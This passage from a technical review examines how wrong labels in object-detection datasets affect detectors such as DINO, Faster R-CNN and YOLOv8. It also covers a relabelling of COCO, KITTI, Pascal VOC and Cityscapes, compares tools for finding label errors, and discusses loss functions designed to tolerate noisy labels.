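At 20%, DINO has the highest AP, FCOS has lost the fewest points and ATSS has lost the smallest share of its clean AP. For someone who cannot clean their training labels, the remaining AP matters most, which favors DINO. The share lost better indicates whether a design tolerates label errors, and by that measure DINO does worse than RetinaNet, which is five years older. At 40%, however, DINO keeps 32% of its clean AP, slightly more than ATSS with 30% and far more than Faster R-CNN with 3%.

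Ryoo and colleagues conclude that detectors have become more robust as they have improved. Better detectors do keep a higher AP when trained on corrupted labels, but much of DINO's advantage comes from its higher AP before the labels are corrupted. The table also gives no margins of error.

The comparison between RetinaNet and FCOS is more instructive, because both start at 36.5. FCOS is ahead by 2.1 points at 20% and by 7.2 points at 40%. Their different assignment rules could produce this gap, since a misplaced box can make RetinaNet lose a well-fitting positive anchor, while the FCOS point at the object's centre usually stays positive. But the detectors also differ in other ways, including their box losses, and Ryoo and colleagues note that other anchor settings might change the result.

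The results at 40% suggest that assignment matters more as labels get worse. At that rate, 36% of the objects would still have an annotation with the right class (0.6 × 0.6). An ideal network trained with cross-entropy would therefore give a dog a score of about 0.36 for "dog", well above the score of ordinary background. Since AP depends only on the order of the scores, wrong classes and missing annotations alone do not explain why Faster R-CNN has an AP of 1.0.

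Ryoo and colleagues attribute the two-stage detector's worse results to its proposal stage, which also learns from the wrong labels. But Wu and colleagues found that missing annotations hardly affected that stage. The second stage's errors may matter more. In the combined setting at 20%, false detections on background lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 3.0 to 4.0 for the three one-stage detectors, and missed objects lowered it by 9.7 points, compared with 6.4 to 7.4.

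Other comparisons of one-stage and two-stage detectors are harder to interpret. With half of the class labels wrong, Michielsen's YOLOv8 lost 12% of its AP on PASCAL VOC and his Faster R-CNN lost 48%. But YOLOv8 was pre-trained on COCO, which contains all 20 PASCAL classes with mostly correct labels, and the thesis mentions no such pre-training for Faster R-CNN. On the brain scans, whose classes are not in COCO, YOLOv8 lost 38%. That dataset is also much smaller, so the larger loss does not prove that pre-training made the difference.

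Chan, Gujarati and colleagues conclude that one-stage detectors are more robust in images with many objects. They compared three datasets averaging 7.2, 5.4 and 1.4 objects per image, but the datasets also differ in size and subject. On the traffic photographs, the better of the two YOLOv3 versions beat Faster R-CNN after training on faulty labels. However, it was also ahead with clean labels (AP of 43.5 against 34.6), so its higher score is weak evidence that it tolerates faulty labels better. On the chest X-rays, Faster R-CNN kept the highest OPD, even though Chan and colleagues count these among the crowded images that favour one-stage detectors.

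### Hard examples, backbones and ensembles

Some detectors train mainly on the candidates with the highest loss, on the assumption that these are the most useful examples. Wrong labels cause many of these high losses, so this selection should make a detector more vulnerable to noise. Online hard example mining (OHEM) adds it to Faster R-CNN. With clean labels, OHEM raised AP from 37.4 to 37.7. With 10% combined noise, it lowered AP from 33.1 to 32.9, and the reduction grew to 1.3 points at 20% noise and 3.1 points at 30%. At 20%, false detections on background and missed objects lowered AP more with OHEM than without it.

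Changing the backbone had about as much effect as changing the detector. With ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN fell from 43.0 AP on clean labels to 34.8 at 20% combined noise, a loss of 19%. With ResNet-50 it lost 29%. The ConvNeXt version also had a higher AP at that noise level than ATSS with ResNet-50. With Swin, a transformer, Faster R-CNN fell from 41.2 to 32.2, a loss of 22%.

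A backbone with deformable convolutions, which learn where to sample the image around each point, did not hold up as well. Its accuracy fell 34%, from 41.4 to 27.4, and it lost most of its lead over ResNet-50. Ryoo and colleagues suggest that wrong labels misdirect the sampling. They attribute Swin's tolerance to its view of the whole image, but ConvNeXt, which lacks Swin's attention mechanism, did even better, so that can't be the whole explanation. They also tried two training methods, OA-MIL and Soft Teacher, and only Soft Teacher helped.

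Chan, Gujarati and colleagues combined their three separately trained detectors into an ensemble, which kept a box if most of them predicted it. The ensemble's OPD was on average 34% higher than the individual detectors'. In the simulated traffic scenes, however, it did worse than Faster R-CNN alone, because both YOLOv3 versions were much weaker there and could outvote it. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and detection.

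In the same study, replacing cross-entropy with focal loss helped less consistently. It lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP on the traffic photographs from 34.6 to 30.6, and it helped more at the higher error rate than at the lower one.

### Why the studies disagree

Two studies that both report "20% noise" can have corrupted their labels very differently. For example, *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* and Michielsen's Delft thesis don't count spurious boxes the same way. In the first, Chadwick and Newman added at most one per image, which they warn makes their rates hard to compare across kinds of error. In a dataset with as many objects per image as COCO, one extra box in half of the images would amount to 6% of the annotations, whereas Michielsen's 50% rate means one extra box for every two annotations.

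*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a paper on measuring agreement between annotators, reviews the assumptions behind earlier simulations of label errors. Several of these simulations make box errors proportional to the object's size, draw errors from uniform or normal distributions, and confuse all classes with equal probability. These convenient assumptions leave out errors that repeat in similar images, which are harder for a detector to average out.

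Michielsen's box errors are an exception to the first assumption. He moved box centres by up to 10% of the image's width and height, whatever the size of the object. This is a modest shift for a large object, but it would often move a distant pedestrian's box off the pedestrian entirely. On PASCAL VOC, the altered boxes had a mean IoU of only about 0.55 with the originals. On VisDrone, a set of drone photographs with many tiny objects, YOLOv8 lost 35% of its AP when half of the boxes were misplaced. Scaling the shifts to the image rather than the object probably accounts for part of the difference from PASCAL VOC.

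Accuracy also depends on how much correct data is left. In Michielsen's tests on PASCAL VOC, the "person" class had by far the most wrong labels because it has the most annotations, yet it was among the classes that lost the least accuracy. "Sofa", which has few annotations, lost the most when annotations were missing. Corrupting 20% of the labels leaves a common class with thousands of correct examples and a rare one with perhaps a few hundred, so results from large datasets may understate the accuracy lost on small ones.

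### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The detectors in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. A short search of arXiv in October 2026 found no repeat of the four-error comparison on detectors introduced in 2025 or 2026, such as YOLO26. It is therefore unknown whether the newer detectors' changes to assignment and box regression make them more or less sensitive to wrong labels.

Some recent papers come close to measuring how wrong labels affect detector accuracy. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* adds label errors at rates of 5%, 10% and 20% to four farming datasets, but measures how well a program finds them. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) includes YOLOv10 and YOLOv11, but it degrades the images and leaves the labels unchanged.

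*Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) compares Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR after training on human labels and on machine-made ones. The label errors are real, so the experiment doesn't control their rate or type. The paper also explains that if the test annotations come from the same source as the human training labels, they reflect the same labelling habits and mistakes, which favours the detector trained on those labels. The experiment therefore includes a second set of test annotations made independently. The simulations on COCO and PASCAL VOC have the same weakness, since their "clean" labels contain errors too.

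## Which label errors do real datasets contain, and can they be found?

In four widely used detection datasets, missing annotations and misplaced boxes are far more common than wrong classes. Software can point reviewers to many of these errors, but in a 2026 test on COCO, the best method found only about half of the errors at its best setting, and more than 60% of its suggestions were false alarms.

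### Relabelling four datasets

In September 2026, Penquitt and colleagues published new annotations for COCO's 5,000 validation images, Pascal VOC 2012, KITTI and Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. They split the work into short tasks for paid crowd workers. For each image and class, three workers in turn put a point on every object that might belong to the class, adding to the points already there. Two workers then drew and checked a box for each point. Finally, at least 11 workers chose each object's class or answered "can't solve".

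The share of votes for each class forms a soft label, such as 0.8 for "car" and 0.2 for "van". Some objects, including those that workers found hard to identify, received 22 to 44 votes. Experts merged duplicate boxes.

The workers saw a suggested class for each object, and people tend to accept suggestions. To measure this bias, the team had workers label a sample of objects again without suggestions. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class got 90% of the votes when workers saw it and 73% when they didn't. A statistical correction lowered the 90% figure to 81%. The team found no such bias in KITTI.

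The project paid for 5,000 hours of work at €4.50 an hour, or €22,500. Searching for objects takes up much of the time on COCO because it has 80 classes. One worker needed about 2.5 seconds to check an image for one class, so having three workers check all 80 classes takes 10 minutes of work per image. Checking COCO's 118,000 training images this way would take almost 20,000 hours, not including the time to draw boxes.

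The new COCO annotations cover 51,487 objects, 40% more than the original 36,781. The increase was 60% for KITTI, 8.6% for Pascal VOC and 5.1% for Cityscapes. Much of COCO's increase comes from piles and rows of similar objects. The number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, apples from 239 to 1,186, and books from 1,161 to 3,218. Some classes shrank, such as televisions (from 288 to 172), and Penquitt and colleagues attribute these decreases to ambiguous objects and inconsistent labelling rules.

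### Do missing annotations dominate?

Penquitt and colleagues compared each new box with the original ones. They counted an object as missing if its highest IoU with any original box was at most 0.1, and as misplaced if it was between 0.1 and 0.5. They counted a class as wrong if the IoU was above 0.7 but the class names differed. Their loose criterion included objects of any size if at least half of the votes agreed on the class. The strict one required 80% agreement and a height of at least 40 pixels. The table gives the number of errors as a percentage of the original labels.

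| Dataset | Criterion | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Loose | 44.1 | 21.0 | 0.7 |
| COCO | Strict | 7.3 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| KITTI | Loose | 57.4 | 18.1 | 2.6 |
| KITTI | Strict | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Pascal VOC | Loose | 11.6 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Pascal VOC | Strict | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes | Loose | 8.4 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes | Strict | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Under the loose criterion, missing annotations are the main source of label errors in all four datasets, as Penquitt and colleagues conclude, but under the strict one misplaced boxes are more common in COCO, KITTI and Pascal VOC. Cityscapes looks like an exception because workers did not redo its training images; they saw the original boxes and only had to add objects. On the 500 validation images, which they annotated from scratch, the strict criterion gives 571 misplaced boxes and 483 missing ones.

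The size limit causes this reversal. With 80% agreement but no size limit, COCO has 11,855 missing annotations and 6,152 misplaced boxes. With the size limit and only 50% agreement, it has 3,182 missing annotations and 3,983 misplaced boxes. Missing annotations therefore outnumber misplaced boxes among small objects but not among larger ones. The strict percentages also understate how often larger objects have errors, because the denominator still includes the original labels of small objects.

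KITTI's figure of 57.4% needs a further correction because it includes the dataset's "don't care" regions, which the original annotators left unlabelled on purpose. Of the 22,710 missing annotations, 16,060 are inside these regions. Outside them, there are 6,650 missing annotations and 6,698 misplaced boxes, each about 17% of the original labels. Unlabelled objects in a "don't care" region do no harm if training excludes the region from the loss. Penquitt and colleagues attribute a substantial part of COCO's missing annotations to a similar convention, its crowd regions.

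A separate check gave quite different rates of missing annotations. If the missing annotations equal 44.1% of COCO's original labels, the original annotators left out about 31% of all objects (0.441/1.441). But when experts searched 600 COCO images for overlooked objects, they found that the original annotations lacked 13.1% and the new ones 6.1%. The experts may have treated crowds differently, or their sample may have contained fewer crowds. For Pascal VOC, the expert search gave the higher rate, 18.6% compared with about 10%.

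Missing boxes can also be mistaken for misplaced ones. An unlabelled apple next to a labelled one counts as a misplaced box if it overlaps its neighbour's box by more than 0.1.

Wrong classes may be more common than the table suggests, because two boxes with different classes and an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7 don't count as any kind of error. An expert who looked at 200 random labels from COCO's original annotations judged six certainly wrong (3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.4%).

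Another part of the study gives an estimate for spurious boxes, which the table omits. In COCO, 3,057 original boxes had no counterpart in the new annotations. Reviewers decided that 2,037 marked real objects that the new workers had missed, and rejected the other 1,020. The rejected boxes are 2.8% of the original labels, so spurious boxes may be about as common as wrong classes.

### Small errors in many boxes

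These counts treat a box as correctly placed if its IoU with the new one is above 0.5. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung, in *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, studied the smaller errors and their effect on test scores. A test measures how well a detection overlaps the annotation, while the user wants to know how well it overlaps the object. The difference between the two has a limit because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality: the distance between two boxes is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third box. It follows that:

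IoU(detection, annotation) − e ≤ IoU(detection, object) ≤ IoU(detection, annotation) + e

The annotation's own error, e, is 1 − IoU(annotation, object). To estimate e, Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung compared 165,840 original COCO boxes with versions that another team had corrected. The IoU averaged 0.89 overall, about 0.80 for boxes less than 32 pixels wide and high, and 0.97 for boxes at least 96 pixels wide and high.

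A detection with a measured IoU of 0.6 would therefore have an IoU with the real object between 0.4 and 0.8 if the object is small, and between 0.57 and 0.63 if it is large. These ranges use the average annotation error, so individual boxes can fall outside them. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung conclude that AP may be considerably too high or too low, especially for small objects and strict IoU thresholds.

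For their calculations, they assume that errors in pixels follow the same distribution for boxes of every size, whereas most simulations make the errors proportional to the object's size. But they had first removed 42% of the paired boxes as outliers because at least one corner coordinate differed by an unusually large number of pixels. This probably removed many errors on large objects, which makes the errors look smaller and less dependent on size than they are.

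### What this means for simulated errors

Many of the earlier experiments change 5 to 50% of the class labels at random. In the four relabelled datasets, experts judged between 0.5 and 3% of the original class labels certainly wrong, so even a 5% flip rate is near the top of the plausible range. The real mistakes shown by Penquitt and colleagues also tend to involve similar classes, such as a person labelled as a rider, whereas a random flip can label a dog as a toaster. Experiments with 20% or more random flips are therefore weak evidence about datasets like these, though they may be relevant to careless machine labelling or deliberate attacks.

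Simulated rates of 5 to 20% are more realistic for missing annotations and misplaced boxes. However, most experiments delete boxes at random, which is milder than what happens in practice because annotators mainly overlook small, hidden or crowded objects.

### Test scores on the new annotations

Correcting the test labels lowers most scores on COCO. The AP of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that finds objects named in a text prompt, falls from 56.9 to 52.1. Its AP drops from 40.1 to 28.0 for small objects but hardly changes for large ones (72.6 to 72.9). Penquitt and colleagues limited this comparison to objects with at least 80% agreement, so ambiguous objects did not cause the drop.

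They report that the ranking of detectors remains largely stable, which is a fair description of the COCO results. All six detectors in the test lose between 0.1 and 5.2 points, and only neighbours in the ranking swap places, RT-DETR with YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN with YOLO-World.

On KITTI, the ranking changes much more. Grounding DINO rises from fourth to first as its AP increases from 29.2 to 39.4. RT-DETR, which was trained on KITTI's own labels and had ranked first, falls from 78.5 to 27.3. The added objects in "don't care" regions cannot fully explain this drop, because most of them are small and RT-DETR's AP on large objects also falls, from 80.2 to 44.4. The annotators of the two sets probably also drew boxes or separated similar classes differently, which would favour RT-DETR on the original labels.

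### How programs look for label errors

Three methods flag possible label errors where the annotations disagree with a trained detector's predictions. They differ in how they measure disagreement.

In 2024, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues, in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, proposed using the training loss itself as the measure. Their method works as follows:

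1. A trained two-stage detector proposes boxes for an image. The program adds all annotated boxes to the proposals, so every annotation gets a score even where the detector sees only background.
2. The program computes the first stage's classification loss and box loss for each proposal, using the existing annotations as targets, just as in training.
3. The second stage refines and classifies the boxes, and the program computes its two losses in the same way.
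4. The sum of the four losses is the box's score. Among overlapping boxes, non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest loss instead of the highest confidence. Reviewers then work down the list from the highest loss.

Each kind of error increases different parts of this sum. An unlabelled object increases the first stage's classification loss, because the detector finds an object where the annotations imply background. A spurious box increases both stages' classification losses, a wrong class increases only the second stage's, and a misplaced box increases the box losses.

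Schubert and colleagues also prove when the loss separates wrong class labels from correct ones. Suppose a share f of labels are random flips among C classes, and the detector's class probabilities differ from the shares of labels by at most κ. Then:

loss of a correct label < −log(1 − f − κ) < −log(κ + f/(C − 1)) < loss of a wrong label

With 20% flips, 80 classes and κ = 0.05, correct labels have a loss below 0.29 and wrong ones a loss above 2.95, so any threshold in between separates them. If all the flipped dog labels were "cat", the lower limit on the loss of wrong labels would drop to 1.39. If most dogs had the label "cat", the method would flag the correct labels instead. The argument also fails if the detector has memorised the wrong labels.

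ObjectLab, a tool from the software company Cleanlab, gives each image three scores, one each for overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and swapped classes. A low score marks the image as suspicious. Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller explain in *Automated Quality Assurance for Object Detection Datasets* that the tool needs only the annotations and any detector's predictions, ideally from a detector that was not trained on that image. A confident prediction far from any annotation lowers the overlooked-object score, particularly if the detector is usually right about that class.

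The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores. If two scores are 0.9 and the third is 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43, while the ordinary average is 0.63. A single kind of error can therefore move an image towards the top of the review list.

MetaDetect, from 2021, trains a second model to estimate the probability that each of the detector's predictions is correct. This model combines many small decision trees. As Penquitt and colleagues describe in their 2025 study of KITTI's pedestrians, a prediction counts as correct if it has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotation. MetaDetect flags a possible label error where the second model rates a prediction as probably correct but the prediction matches no annotation.

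On held-out pedestrian data, the second model correctly judged 94 to 96% of predictions. But it learns from the same annotations it is meant to check. If annotators always skip distant pedestrians, the model can learn that predictions of distant pedestrians are usually wrong.

### From simulated errors to real ones

Schubert and colleagues tested loss inspection by altering 20% of the labels in two datasets, split equally among the four kinds of error. One dataset consists of handwritten letters pasted into COCO photographs, and the other of street scenes in clear daylight. They measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall in finding label errors, given in percent. The best F1 scores for loss inspection were 91 to 96 on the letters but only 28 to 57 on the street scenes. In every experiment it beat three alternative rankings, including one by the detector's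 confidence.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested ObjectLab on COCO images that several annotators had reviewed and on computer-generated scenes with planted errors. They report that it ranked mislabelled images better than the alternatives on both.

The 2026 relabelling provided a large test on real errors. Penquitt and colleagues used it to compare the three methods with a simple baseline, which takes all detections that do not match an annotation of the same class and sorts them by the detector's confidence. The table gives each method's best F1 under the loose criterion.

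| Method | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ranking | 43.5 | 59.3 | 44.1 | 34.2 |
| Loss inspection | 19.2 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 26.0 |
| ObjectLab | 30.8 | 36.9 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| MetaDetect | 31.1 | 24.3 | 36.1 | 28.1 |

Confidence ranking performed best on all four datasets. On COCO, it found 51% of the errors with a precision of 38%. Since the list contains about 24,000 errors, reviewers would have to check roughly 33,000 boxes, or six to seven per image, to find half of them. Checking every unmatched detection would find 98% of the errors, but at 2% precision, reviewers would have to check more than a million boxes.

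The comparison is unfair to loss inspection, which needs a two-stage detector and so used Cascade R-CNN. The other methods used Grounding DINO, whose AP on COCO's original labels was more than twice as high (46.9 against 20.3). When all methods used Cascade R-CNN, ObjectLab had the highest F1 score on COCO (27.9), followed by confidence ranking (24.8), MetaDetect (23.7) and loss inspection (19.2). The gap between confidence ranking and loss inspection shrank from 24 points to 6.

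This Cascade R-CNN was also weaker than the detectors in Schubert and colleagues' original study. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, it had an AP of 34 on COCO and 41 on Pascal VOC, while theirs had 54 and 83.

The list of real errors also leaves out spurious boxes, so although loss inspection can find them, this benchmark would usually count them as false alarms. When Schubert and colleagues checked the 200 boxes with the highest loss in KITTI by hand, 75 of the 96 errors they found were spurious boxes. ObjectLab was not designed for this test either, because it scores images rather than boxes. To get a score for each box, Penquitt and colleagues had to multiply its image score by the confidence of each unmatched detection.

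The two studies also define confidence ranking differently. Schubert and colleagues ranked all detections, including those that matched an annotation, so many confident and correct detections appeared near the top as false alarms. Among their top 200 suggestions for COCO, 24.5% pointed to a real error. Keeping only suggestions that barely overlapped any annotation raised the figure to 61% for COCO, and from 11.5% to 71.5% for Pascal VOC. In a company's own collection of car photographs, labeled for parts such as doors and mirrors, it was 97%.

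Penquitt and colleagues see a significant gap between synthetic and real errors. The lower scores on real errors support this, but changes in the detector, baseline and error types account for some of the difference. Loss inspection's lead over confidence ranking had already shrunk in the simulations when the detector was trained on labels that contained errors, as it would be in practice. On the street scenes, with one of the two backbones, the lead fell from 25 points to 4.

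The best method also depends on which errors matter. Under the strict criterion, MetaDetect did better than confidence ranking on KITTI, with an F1 of 40.7 against 28.8. It led by less than one point on COCO and Pascal VOC, and trailed on Cityscapes.

### Checking the suggestions and retraining

People still have to confirm the suggested errors. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check suggested pedestrian errors in KITTI by answering short questions, such as whether the box showed a real human. Collecting eleven answers to one question took 38 seconds per box in total. Drawing a box took 44 seconds, and someone would still have had to check it. The relabelling showed that at least 18% of pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate.

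The suggestions helped reviewers correct hundreds of these errors with far less effort than annotating from scratch, but even the best methods missed up to 66%. Penquitt and colleagues also warn that low-quality checks can introduce more errors than they remove. They describe another approach, active label cleaning, which ranks examples for review by comparing the estimated probability that a label is correct with how hard the example is to label. This can save reviewers from spending time on objects they would disagree about anyway.

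The evidence that retraining on corrected labels improves a detector is mixed. Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung report that the team whose corrected COCO boxes they used found significant improvements on both COCO and Open Images. Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on the original and the new annotations, and tested each version on both sets. The table shows how many AP points the detectors gained or lost by training on the new annotations.

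| Dataset | Detector | Tested on original labels | Tested on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Cityscapes | RT-DETR | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Cityscapes | YOLOv8 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Pascal VOC | Faster R-CNN | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Pascal VOC | RT-DETR | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| Pascal VOC | YOLOv8 | −2.2 | +0.9 |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | −36.3 | +28.6 |
| KITTI | RT-DETR | −44.0 | +34.1 |
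| KITTI | YOLOv8 | −43.4 | +27.5 |

The detectors always did better on the new labels after training on them, but most did worse on the original ones. Part of each gain may come from learning the new annotators' conventions. Only Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes and RT-DETR on Pascal VOC improved on both sets of labels, and RT-DETR gained just 0.1 points on the original set. Penquitt and colleagues note that an independent comparison would need a third set of annotations or a different task.

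They also tried using the vote shares as class targets instead of a single class. This made RT-DETR's confidence scores somewhat more accurate, but the results for YOLOv8 were mixed. They suspect that current loss functions limit the benefit, because these losses were designed for objects with one certain class.

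## Can the loss itself be made tolerant of wrong labels?

Relabelling is expensive, so many researchers leave the wrong labels in place and change the loss to reduce the labels' influence. This has worked best for missing annotations. In one test, giving unlabelled regions less weight recovered most of the accuracy lost to wrong background targets. Losses that tolerate wrong classes have a mathematical guarantee, but detectors do not meet its conditions.

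### The symmetry condition

When annotators flip class labels at random, the scores that minimise cross-entropy become less confident. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses whose minimiser stays the same. They proved that a loss has this property if its values for all K possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the scores p:

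L(p, 1) + L(p, 2) + … + L(p, K) = C

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose annotators replace the true class with probability ω and pick each of the others equally often, and let R be a network's average loss on correct labels. By the symmetry condition, the losses for the K − 1 wrong labels add up to C minus the loss for the correct one. The average loss on the noisy labels is therefore:

R_noisy = (1 − ω) · R + ω/(K − 1) · (C − R) = ωC/(K − 1) + (1 − ωK/(K − 1)) · R

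The first term of the result is the same for every network. The factor in front of R is positive when ω is below (K − 1)/K, the same limit below which cross-entropy keeps the classes in order. So below that limit, the network with the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones.

Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. It sums the absolute differences between the scores and the one-hot target, which with softmax gives 2 − 2p_u for the annotated class u. Summed over all K possible labels, the loss is always 2K − 2. With three classes, scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give losses of 0.6, 1.6 and 1.8, which total 4. Scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give the same total. For cross-entropy, the totals are 4.3 and 9.2. Random flips therefore penalise a confident network more than a less confident one under cross-entropy, but not under MAE.

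Ghosh and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels in two image-classification datasets and averaged the results of six runs. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 58.9% with cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with MAE. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 30.8% with cross-entropy and to 53.3% with MAE. MAE did not preserve the original accuracy there, but the theorem describes the minimiser of the expected loss, which a network trained on 50,000 images may not reach. Squared error reached 52.6% on CIFAR-10 with the same share of flipped labels. It is not symmetric, but unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit, which may matter as much as symmetry in practice.

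### Slow fitting and a compromise

MAE is slow to train. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained classifiers on clean labels from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after 7 passes through the data, while MAE never got above 38.3% in 2,000 passes. Their compromise is generalised cross-entropy:

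L_q = (1 − p_u^q) / q

The exponent q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p_u, which is half of MAE. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw output for the annotated class has magnitude p_u^q · (1 − p_u). The table gives this magnitude for three cases with 80 classes.

| Loss | Wrong label "cat" on a dog (cat score 0.03) | Correct label, trained network (0.95) | Correct label, untrained network (0.0125) |
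|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Generalised, q = 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 1 − p_u | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.012 |

The last column shows the reason for the slow start. A correct label on an object that the network has not learned yet has the same effect on the loss as a wrong label, so a loss that gives less weight to wrong labels also gives less weight to these correct ones.

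With q = 0.7, a value that Zhang and Sabuncu used, the compromise tolerates wrong labels almost as well as MAE. If 20% of dogs are labeled "cat", the loss is lowest at a dog score of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for cross-entropy. A truncated version goes further and ignores every example whose annotated class scores below a threshold such as 0.5. Zhang and Sabuncu warn that this would discard most of the data at the start of training.

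For classification, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making any loss symmetric and applies it to several losses, including generalised cross-entropy. *Loss Functions Robust to the Presence of Label Errors* proposes two losses that reduce or remove the influence of hard examples, which focal loss emphasises. On artificially corrupted data, classifiers trained with these two losses were better at finding label errors than those trained with cross-entropy or focal loss. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) argues for such losses because networks trained with standard ones tend to fit the wrong labels, after which their scores can no longer be used to identify the errors.

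### Does the guarantee carry over to detection?

The theorem assumes that every class is equally likely to be mislabeled as any other. In a detector with softmax outputs, background is one of the classes, so 20% uniform noise would give a fifth of all road and sky patches an object label. Real errors are far less uniform. Missing annotations turn objects into background, but background is seldom labeled as an object, and most class errors are between similar objects.

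Ghosh and colleagues prove a second theorem for flips that depend on the class, but under stricter conditions. The correct label must remain more common than any single wrong one, and the loss on clean labels must be able to reach zero, which rules out ambiguous objects. MAE gets the blurred animal from the earlier example wrong. The animal is probably a dog but is labeled "cat" 52% of the time, and MAE is lowest when the score for "cat" is 1. Cross-entropy at least keeps the two scores close together. Detectors have many ambiguous candidates even with perfect labels, because the assignment rule turns a gradual change in overlap into a yes or no. In the classification tests, MAE still did well when flips depended on the class, with 97.1% on the digits against 57.8% for cross-entropy.

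Absolute error, which is 1 − p for an object and p for background, is also symmetric for a yes-or-no question. If annotators miss 40% of similar objects at random, the score that minimizes the loss is still 1, compared with 0.60 for cross-entropy. But if they miss 60% of distant pedestrians, the best score for those pedestrians is 0. A network that minimized this loss perfectly would give every candidate a score of 0 or 1, so AP would have little ranking to measure.

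Background also makes slow fitting worse. RetinaNet starts with object scores of about 0.01. At that score, cross-entropy has a slope of 0.99 for a positive prediction and 0.01 for a negative one, while absolute error has a slope of 0.0099 for both. With 20 positives and 100,000 negatives, the total gradient from background is about 50 times that from objects under cross-entropy and 5,000 times under absolute error. A detector trained with absolute error could easily learn to report no objects.

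Finally, the theorem treats each example's label as fixed before training. In a detector, the assignment rule sets the targets, so they can change with the network's own scores or with a misplaced box. To address this source of error, *Learning From Noisy Anchors for One Stage Object Detection* (Li, 2020) replaces the yes-or-no targets of anchors with soft ones, based on a "cleanliness" score for each anchor.

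Even a perfect solution for wrong classes would leave most real errors in place, because missing annotations and misplaced boxes are far more common.

### Predicting the variance of a box

For misplaced boxes, the network can learn which coordinates are uncertain. He, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Bounding Box Regression with Uncertainty for Accurate Object Detection*, let it predict each coordinate as a normal distribution with mean x̂ and standard deviation σ. Their KL loss measures how far this distribution is from the annotated coordinate x. Without its constants, it is:

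L = (x − x̂)² / (2σ²) + ½ · log σ²

The first term divides the squared error by the variance, and the second keeps the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. The gradient with respect to the predicted coordinate is (x̂ − x)/σ², so doubling σ cuts the annotation's effect on the gradient to a quarter.

For a group of similar edges, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error. If the typical error is 0.1 for clear edges and 0.5 for edges hidden behind a tree, the slopes are 0.1/0.01 = 10 and 0.5/0.25 = 2. A hidden edge therefore affects training a fifth as much as a clear one, whereas under squared error it would have five times the effect. To keep the slope from becoming very large when σ is small, the network predicts log σ² instead of σ, and the loss switches to a form like smooth L1 for errors above 1.

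But the network has to predict σ from the image, without seeing the annotation. If an annotator misplaces a single clear edge by 0.5, σ stays at 0.1 and the mistake produces a gradient five times as large as a typical error does, as it would under squared error. The loss can give less weight to kinds of edges on which annotators disagree, but not to an isolated mistake.

It can also discount correct labels on hard objects, because (x − x̂)² is large whether the annotation or the prediction is wrong. Training raises σ as long as σ is smaller than the error. Suppose the detector misplaces an edge of a small, correctly labelled object by 1.0. When σ rises from 0.1 to 1, the loss falls from 47.7 to 0.5 and its slope from 100 to 1, although the predicted box has not improved. The clear edges, whose slope is 10, then dominate training.

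On COCO, the KL loss raised the AP of Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, from 38.6 to 39.5. The gain came from precise boxes, with AP at an IoU threshold of 0.9 rising from 11.3 to 15.8, while AP at 0.5 fell from 59.8 to 58.9. This pattern would fit a detector that improves on clear edges and neglects hard ones, but the experiment does not establish that cause. He and colleagues used COCO's ordinary annotations, so we can infer little from the result about badly drawn boxes.

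Wang and colleagues object that the KL loss assumes accurate annotations for most objects. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) makes the same point about other methods for noisy boxes. That paper covers misaligned pairs of visible and thermal images, where a box drawn on one image is in the wrong place on the other. If all boxes were shifted the same way, a network trained with the KL loss would learn the shift and predict a low variance.

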